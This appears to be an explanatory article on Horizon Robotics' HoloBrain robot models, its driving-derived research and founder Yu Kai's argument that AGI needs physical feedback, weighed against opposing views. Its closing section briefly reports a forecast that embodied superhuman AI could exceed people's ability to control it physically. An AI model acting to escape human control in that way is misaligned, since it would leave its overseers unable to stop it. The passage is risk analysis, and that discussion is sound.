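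The spatial enhancer deals with a basic problem of cameras, which is that a pixel shows the direction of an object but not its distance. For each patch of the image, it takes a series of points at different depths along the line of sight and converts each point's 3D position into a list of numbers eₖ. The network estimates the probability pₖ that the object is at that depth, and then adds the lists together in proportion:

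position code = Σ pₖeₖ.

If the network estimates an 80% chance that a cup is half a metre away, the code mostly describes that point. The action network also receives a description of the robot's body, including how many links separate each pair of joints, so the same model can control arms of different shapes.

HoloBrain-0 was trained on 3,547 hours of robot work, simulation and human video. In ten real-world tasks, with about 20 attempts at each, its larger version succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 69% for π0.5, a well-known model from the American company Physical Intelligence. HoloBrain-0 was better at folding clothes (75% against 50%) but worse at placing an empty cup (70% against 95%).

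This model learns by imitation, a method Yu distrusts in driving, and its developers had to deal with the same weakness. They grouped the robot's failures by cause and recorded two- or three-second demonstrations of how to recover from each kind. They also plan to add reinforcement learning.

By November 2026, *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had described a larger successor, trained on 10,007 hours of data from 15 kinds of body, counting human hands as one. The team rewrote each robot's description so that every joint's axis points the same way in the model's coordinates. Their scores give partial credit for progress through a task, which makes them more lenient than success rates.

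| Test on real robots | HoloBrain-0.5, average progress | π0.5, average progress |
|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks, 200 demonstrations each | 94.5% | 86.3% |
| Eleven harder tasks, two-armed robots | 79.1% | 69.4% |
| Five tasks learned on one arm model, performed on another | 63.3% | 17.4% |
| Five tasks, single Franka arm | 89.2% | 85.0% |
| Three tasks, two arms on a mobile base | 92.9% | 73.8% |
| Three tasks, Unitree G1 humanoid | 70.2% | 11.0% |

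HoloBrain-0.5's lead over π0.5 was largest when the robot's body changed, but π0.5 was at a disadvantage in the third test. The two types of robot arm send the same kind of data, and π0.5 received no description of the body to tell them apart. The result is therefore good evidence that giving a model such a description helps, but weaker evidence that HoloBrain-0.5 is the better model in general.

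For the humanoid test, HoloMotion-1 moved the body while HoloBrain-0.5 planned the task. *HoloAgent-0* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which HoloMotion adjusts the torso, steadies the robot for HoloBrain's work and helps it recover if contact goes wrong. The G1 put a bag on a table and returned every time, but it averaged only 28% progress at handing a bag to a person. All three tasks had required new demonstrations on the G1. HoloBrain-0.5 also has no memory and acts only on what its cameras see at that moment.

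### What Horizon reused from driving

The published lists of training data for HoloMotion-1 and both HoloBrain models include no driving data, and nothing in the reports suggests that the models began as driving models. However, HoloBrain draws on some of Horizon's work on cars, and the connection can be traced through several papers.

*Sparse4D* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to find objects in 3D using several cameras, tested on the nuScenes driving recordings. The method starts with rough boxes where objects might be, places points in and around each box, finds where those points appear in every camera image, and uses the image information there to correct the box. Four of the five researchers then helped adapt the method for indoor scenes in *BIP3D* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024). They had to change it because a car's cameras stay in fixed positions, while a robot's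 cameras move and vary in number. Many points fell outside the view of any given camera, which made training harder until the team excluded them.

BIP3D also introduced the spatial enhancer. *SEM* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which describes the next model in the line, credits the idea of sampling points along a camera's line of sight to BIP3D and to BEVDet, a method for detecting objects around cars. HoloBrain-0 also uses the enhancer, and the same four researchers worked on it. Horizon thus drew on people and techniques from driving, which supports Yu's claim that cars and other robots face similar perception problems.

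It is much weaker support for the idea that learning to drive teaches a machine something useful for other robots. BIP3D started from the trained weights of GroundingDINO, a general model for finding objects in pictures. Using those weights added 6.0 points to its detection score, slightly more than its 5.7-point lead over the previous best system. The BIP3D paper also says that indoor and outdoor detection have developed quite differently because the distances, objects and sensors differ. A direct test would train one robot model with driving data and an identical one without it, then compare them on the same tasks. The HoloBrain reports describe no such experiment.

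### The shortage of robot data

Even if the methods carry over, manipulation lacks a source of data that cars have. People buy cars with driver assistance because the cars are already useful, and then drive them every day. If 10,000 of those cars each recorded for an hour, they would roughly match HoloBrain-0.5's training set. Robot arms that cannot yet do much work have few buyers, so companies usually have to pay people to operate them and record demonstrations. The HoloBrain-0 report calls the cost of collecting expert demonstrations at scale "prohibitive". Horizon's own recordings supplied 1,653 of the 10,007 hours in HoloBrain-0.5's training set.

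Counting hours overstates the gap, because an hour of motorway driving may contain very little that is new. Horizon's researchers evidently think that quality matters for robots too, since they gave their own recordings 41% of the weight in training HoloBrain-0, although these made up only about 9% of the data by time. Yu also argues that most human driving is not worth learning from, which reduces the advantage that a large fleet of cars would seem to have.

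Developers are also trying substitutes. About a third of HoloBrain-0.5's data came from simulation, and BeingBeyond has trained a model on 200,000 hours of human video. HoloMotion shows that video and simulation can be enough for copying whole-body movements. Handling objects is harder to learn from video, because a recording shows how a hand moves but not how firmly it grips, and a human hand differs from a robot's gripper. HoloBrain-0.5 used only 832 hours of human recordings, in which sensors tracked the hand joints, and its developers call this part of the work exploratory.

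In April 2025, Yu expected Horizon's car business to take off in three to five years and its robotics business in five to ten, or between 2030 and 2035. He said he could see a turning point in autonomous driving but not yet in robotics. About one in twenty of his staff worked on robots, and he thought it unrealistic to expect profits from robotics.

Investors nevertheless put $370 million into D-Robotics over the following year. This fits the forecast if Yu wants to get developers using D-Robotics' chips before the market arrives, as he says NVIDIA did with CUDA. It also means that investors are paying for a market Yu does not expect for years. Machines already on sale with D-Robotics' computers inside, such as Narwal's vacuum cleaners, are much simpler than humanoids.

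## His account of the route to artificial general intelligence, 2023–2026

Yu talks about chips, cars and customers far more than about artificial general intelligence (AGI). His few recorded remarks on AGI grew stronger within a year. In December 2025 he praised large models as groundwork for it, and by September 2026 he was saying that AI would never reach it without feedback from the real world.

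### From ChatGPT to the Yabuli forum

In 2023 a speaker for Horizon opened a talk at an electric-vehicle forum with the rapid rise of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and contrasted it with the development of autonomous driving, according to 42HOW's *China's Electric Vehicle Forum 2023*. Horizon's practical response to large models that year was Nash, the third generation of its BPU processor, which 42HOW's *Horizon Unveils New BPU Architecture for Smart Driving* describes as designed for transformers and large models. Neither item concerns AGI as a goal.

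Laoyaoba reported that at the HSD launch in April 2025, Yu revealed for the first time that Horizon had three laboratories, including one for AGI and one for embodied intelligence, and said it had begun long-term basic research five years earlier. That would be about 2020, before ChatGPT was released, though the AGI laboratory may have got its name later. The research Horizon promoted at the launch was on end-to-end driving, reinforcement learning for encounters between road users, and visual backbones, which are networks that turn an image into numbers other programs can use. A general system could use all of these, but they don't amount to a plan for building one.

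Yu came closer to a theory in his keynote in Shenzhen on 8 December 2025, which is available only in Horizon Robotics' own paraphrase. He said that foundation models had moved AI from intelligence for single tasks to general-purpose intelligence, and that their unexpected new abilities and their combining of text, images and other data laid groundwork for true AGI. He called large driving models the starting point of foundation models for physical AI. He then discussed driving models mostly in commercial terms, saying that they would demonstrate Horizon's abilities and that partners could build their own products on them.

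He also said that the internet captures human behaviour and insight, whereas the essence of AI is to get ever closer to the laws of the physical world. To support this, he said mathematicians had proved that simple, low-dimensional shapes called manifolds lie beneath complicated high-dimensional spaces. For example, each image from a camera with 8 million pixels is one point in a space of 8 million dimensions. But if a car is alone on an unchanging road, and only its distance along the lane, its sideways position and its heading vary, all its images lie on a three-dimensional shape inside that space. A network that finds this shape can describe each image with three numbers.

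Engineers have good practical reasons to think that real data often have this kind of structure, but this is an empirical assumption. The same assumption is common for text, so it gives no reason to prefer a machine with a body.

Yu made his strongest statement at the Yabuli forum in September 2026, where he said that AI in the digital world "will never reach AGI" (永远走不到AGI) without feedback from the real world. Cars and robots would provide that feedback by perceiving, carrying out tasks and accumulating experience in real surroundings. The Beijing news site 千龙网 quoted him in *新商学案例｜国产智驾芯片出货量第一的地平线如何拓展AI应用新场景？* (2026), a report on Horizon. The December keynote had left open the possibility that AGI would emerge from a data centre and be used in robots later. At Yabuli he ruled that out, unless the data centre learned from machines outside it.

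### How Starry and KaKaClaw join two kinds of AI

A Horizon vice president, Lu Peng, had made a related claim that April while promoting a chip the company was about to launch. Gasgoo reported Lu's view that true progress towards AGI depends on fusing physical AI with digital AI. Yu's requirement is different, because it concerns where an AI gets its experience.

The Starry chip runs both the driving system and the cabin's AI, which have usually needed separate computers. The Starry 6P version can perform 650 trillion operations a second and move 273 gigabytes a second to and from memory. Gasgoo's *Horizon Completes Strategic Puzzle* says that combining the computers saves 1,500 to 4,000 yuan per car. Horizon keeps the two functions physically isolated on the chip so that the cabin system can restart without disturbing the driving.

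Memory speed limits how much digital AI a car can run this way. A standard language model has to read all its parameters from memory for every word or word fragment it produces. A model with 7 billion one-byte parameters must read 7 gigabytes each time. At 273 gigabytes a second, it could produce at most 273 ÷ 7 = 39 fragments a second, even if the driving model used no memory bandwidth. That is fast enough for conversation, but the strongest language models are much larger, so Horizon's system also uses models in the cloud.

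KaKaClaw is the operating system that goes with the chip. The driver makes a request in ordinary language, and the software divides it among programs for the cabin, the driving system and the cloud. If a driver asked to stop somewhere quiet for lunch, for example, a language model would find a restaurant and the driving system would take the car there. KaKaClaw also records the owner's habits and builds new routines from them.

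This joins the two kinds of AI in a product, but Gasgoo describes no way for the language model to learn physics from the driving. KaKaClaw mostly learns about its owner, and those memories stay in the car. If an AI needs real-world feedback to become general, someone still has to use the results of driving to train a general model. Horizon's timetable puts the full merger of physical and digital AI after 2030.

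### The case for learning from the physical world

Remarks by Yu, his colleagues and people at other companies fit together into an argument with four premises:

1. The physical world supplies experience that text lacks.
2. Driving takes place in an open world with no script.
3. Cars can gather this experience on a large scale.
4. What an AI learns from it carries over to other tasks.

Yu himself stated the premise about experience at Yabuli. An example shows the difference between reading and acting. A language model can learn from text that wet roads lengthen braking distances. A car can predict that it will stop in 20 metres, then brake and measure a stopping distance of 26 metres. It can use the 6-metre error to correct its model for that road and those tyres, and it can get another such correction every time it brakes.

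Wang Xiaogang, co-founder of the Chinese AI company SenseTime and head of its driving business, said that large models had largely exhausted the value of internet data and that the next stage required new data from interaction with the physical world, according to *Cars Will Fuel AI's Leap to Robots Once Internet Data 'Drained Dry'* (Zhang, 2025). Yu's remarks do not include this reason for urgency. SenseTime's introduction to a 2025 speech by its chief executive, Xu Li, suggests only that human knowledge may not be enough for machines to integrate into the physical world, which could be true even if a machine without a body reached AGI.

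The phrase about an open world with "absolutely no script" is also Yu's, but he used it to explain why so few companies would master autonomous driving, not to discuss AGI. Gasgoo's *Yu Kai on the Next Round of Intelligent Driving* (2026) records the remark from a press session on 15 September 2026. His premise is sound. When a Qianlong reporter rode in a Horizon test car, the car handled a misaligned junction but stopped behind a large truck parked at an angle across a narrow road. It hadn't found a way round after several seconds, and a technician took over.

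Horizon and SenseTime both make the claim about scale. Lu called cars the best environment for gathering high-quality data, and Wang pointed to tens of millions of vehicles. According to 千龙网, more than 8 million cars carry Horizon's chips and have driven over 100 billion kilometres. At an assumed average of 40 kilometres an hour, that is 2.5 billion hours of driving. This is about 25 times the 100 million hours of data that Yao Maoqing of the robot maker AgiBot estimates robots may need to follow open-ended instructions straight out of the box, according to 董 in *机器人“ChatGPT时刻”最快两年！智元姚卯青：先跨过数据、表征与闭环“三堵墙*.

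Those hours contain much less useful data than the total suggests, because not all driving is recorded and sent back. Many of the cars have only basic assistance, so people did most of the driving, and the recordings show the results of their actions rather than the machine's. Wang said that perhaps 1% of human driving data is useful for training, close to Yu's claim that 99% is not worth learning. One percent of 2.5 billion hours is 25 million hours, a quarter of Yao's target, and none of it shows a machine handling objects.

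The weakest part of the argument is the idea that learning carries over from cars to robots. Yu says the computing is nearly the same in both. Su Zhizhong, deputy head of Horizon's research institute, goes further, saying that perception, spatial understanding and motion planning developed on roads can transfer to robots. Su also told Qianlong that Horizon's demonstration arms are mostly fixed to benches because the robots' "brains" are less mature than their control of movement. Wang expects the step from cars to robots to be hard because robots have so many shapes and no standard cameras. Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, called poor generalisation the biggest bottleneck in embodied intelligence, according to 文汇报's *李飞飞、杨立昆纷纷入局，AI“下一个必争之地”会诞生人类智能吗？* (2026).

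AGI would need much more than a transfer from cars to robot arms. What a system learned on roads would have to improve its performance in areas such as law, medicine or business planning, and Horizon's published research on robots does not test for this.

### Does general intelligence need a body?

If all four premises are true, they show that embodied experience is useful for building AGI. To show that it is necessary, Yu needs a further premise, that nothing else can supply what is missing. He asserted this at Yabuli, saying that the digital world cannot give such feedback, but the reported remarks include no argument for it. A third possibility is that controlling cars and robots is simply one application of an intelligence developed elsewhere.

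Mathematics provides the clearest evidence against the view that embodiment is necessary. In July 2025, more than a year before Yu spoke at Yabuli, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal, at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils.

The models solved Olympiad problems without a body, so that ability evidently does not depend on physical feedback. Contest mathematics is only one kind of intellectual work, and the result does not establish that AGI as a whole is possible without physical experience. But anyone who thinks physical feedback is essential to general intelligence has to say which intellectual abilities depend on it.

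These models learned from text written by people with bodies, so they relied on secondhand physical experience. Yu could say this in reply, but it would weaken his case. If a machine can get enough of that experience from human writing, it doesn't need a fleet of cars to collect it again.

Digital systems can also get feedback. A proof checker accepts or rejects each step, and a program passes or fails its tests. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026 that training on human data had reached its limits and that AI must learn from its own interaction with the world. 凤凰网科技's *图灵奖得主重磅发言：AI还"比较弱小且不可靠"* (2026) reports that he illustrated this with a video of a baby playing with toys and with two systems that have no body: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaProof, which proves theorems. Sutton's argument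 therefore favors learning from experience in general, and supports Yu only where that experience has to be physical.

AlphaGo also shows that experience without a body can lead to something new. It improved by playing huge numbers of games against itself, and in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, it made a move that surprised professionals and proved strong.

Some evidence supports a gap in perception. Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a Beijing summit in January 2026 that many models could see fine details more clearly than people, yet had trouble telling front from back or left from right. Lin's team had long tested this with a case called "live subject orientation". Lin also said that models often become less intelligent when developers add vision, though Qwen's latest had stayed roughly level with its text-only counterpart.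 ChinaTalk published a translation of the remarks in *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

This fits Yu's view that AI trained mainly on text is missing something. But Lin was describing one developer's experience early in the year, and his account doesn't establish how to fix the problem. Better image training might close the gap without any machine moving through the world.

Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who founded World Labs, would partly agree with Yu. She considers spatial intelligence, the ability to understand and reason about three-dimensional space, a fundamental piece that AI still lacks (Li, Casado and Torenberg, 2025, *Fei-Fei Li*). World Labs is building world models to supply it for robotics, creative work and computer interfaces. On this view, AI needs to understand space but does not necessarily need a body, since a model could learn a good deal of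 geometry from images and simulated scenes.

Simulation also has limits. Wang Zhongyuan, who heads the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, pointed out that a video generator can show pigs flying beside an aeroplane because it has learned from science-fiction films. Wang wants models to predict the next physical state, such as what happens to a coffee cup at the edge of a table, and told the academy's June 2026 conference that this would take at least several more years, according to DoNews. Real machines can expose such errors, but a few laboratories with robots and cameras might be enough to do that, and another billion kilometres of driving may add little to a model of falling cups.

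Some of China's language-model developers expect the reverse of Yu's order. Tang Jie, founder of the AI company Zhipu, said in January 2026 that models must first learn to combine sight, sound and other senses, and then complete long tasks inside phones and computers. AI can take on a body and enter the physical world only after that, according to ChinaTalk's translation of his remarks. At the same summit, Yang Zhilin, founder of Moonshot AI, focused on making models learn more from each piece of text and handle longer inputs. Lin wanted agents to move into both the digital and physical worlds, and named pouring tea as a goal.

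Yao Shunyu of Tencent, a former OpenAI researcher, raised the most awkward point for Yu, which was that models were already improving through use. The coding company Cursor, for instance, retrained its models every few hours on new data from users. Those users are doing real work, so their data is feedback from the real world in an ordinary sense. If Yu's claim includes such feedback, it is plausible but gives cars no special role. The rest of his remark suggests that he means only feedback from machines that act physically, in which case he has to explain why feedback from millions of users would not be enough.

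The disagreement is partly about definitions. Yu Qian, chairman of the self-driving company QCraft, said in June 2026 that AI had almost entered the AGI era in the digital world but still drove far worse than people (李, 2026, *轻舟智航董事长于骞：用更强“大脑”竞逐物理AI*). By that usage, a system can be close to AGI and still be unable to drive. If AGI must include physical skill, a machine without it is by definition not AGI, and some physical testing becomes almost unavoidable. Yu Kai's claim is most defensible under this second definition, but it is then little guide to how soon machines will master intellectual work.

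Yu draws a comparison with the human brain, which he says runs on about 20 watts (about half a kilowatt-hour a day). The brain proves that general intelligence can run on very little power, which matters greatly for a robot that carries its own battery. An AI in a data centre can use far more, so energy use is a reason to improve robot computers but not an obstacle to AGI without a body.

### Tedious work and the risks of AGI

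Yu said in the Baillie Gifford podcast that if Horizon succeeded, people could "really enjoy being a human". He called a driver stuck in traffic a "slave of the car" and said assembly-line work was too tedious to suit people. He wanted machines to take over such work so that people could choose what to do and create. He did not discuss how people who now earn their living on assembly lines would be paid.

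Neither that interview nor Horizon's account of the December keynote deals with the risks of AGI. Others in China have been more explicit. The computer scientist Huang Tiejun divides the development of AGI into levels, each with its own dangers. 环球网 (2026) reports that he places superhuman cognition in the present and superhuman embodiment around 2035, when machines would exceed people's ability to control them physically. In his view, a body would make an already capable AI harder to stop, a possibility Yu did not address in his Yabuli remark.

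Yin Qi, chairman of the AI company StepFun, expects computers, phones, cars and robots to become different bodies for the same agent. Yin told the July 2026 conference that the industry must decide whom an agent acts for and who is responsible for the consequences, and must keep agents' permissions under control and their actions traceable.

One product, KaKaClaw, deals with some of this by running added skills in an isolated area and blocking unauthorised requests by default. Responsibility is harder to build into software, and for now Horizon leaves it with the driver.
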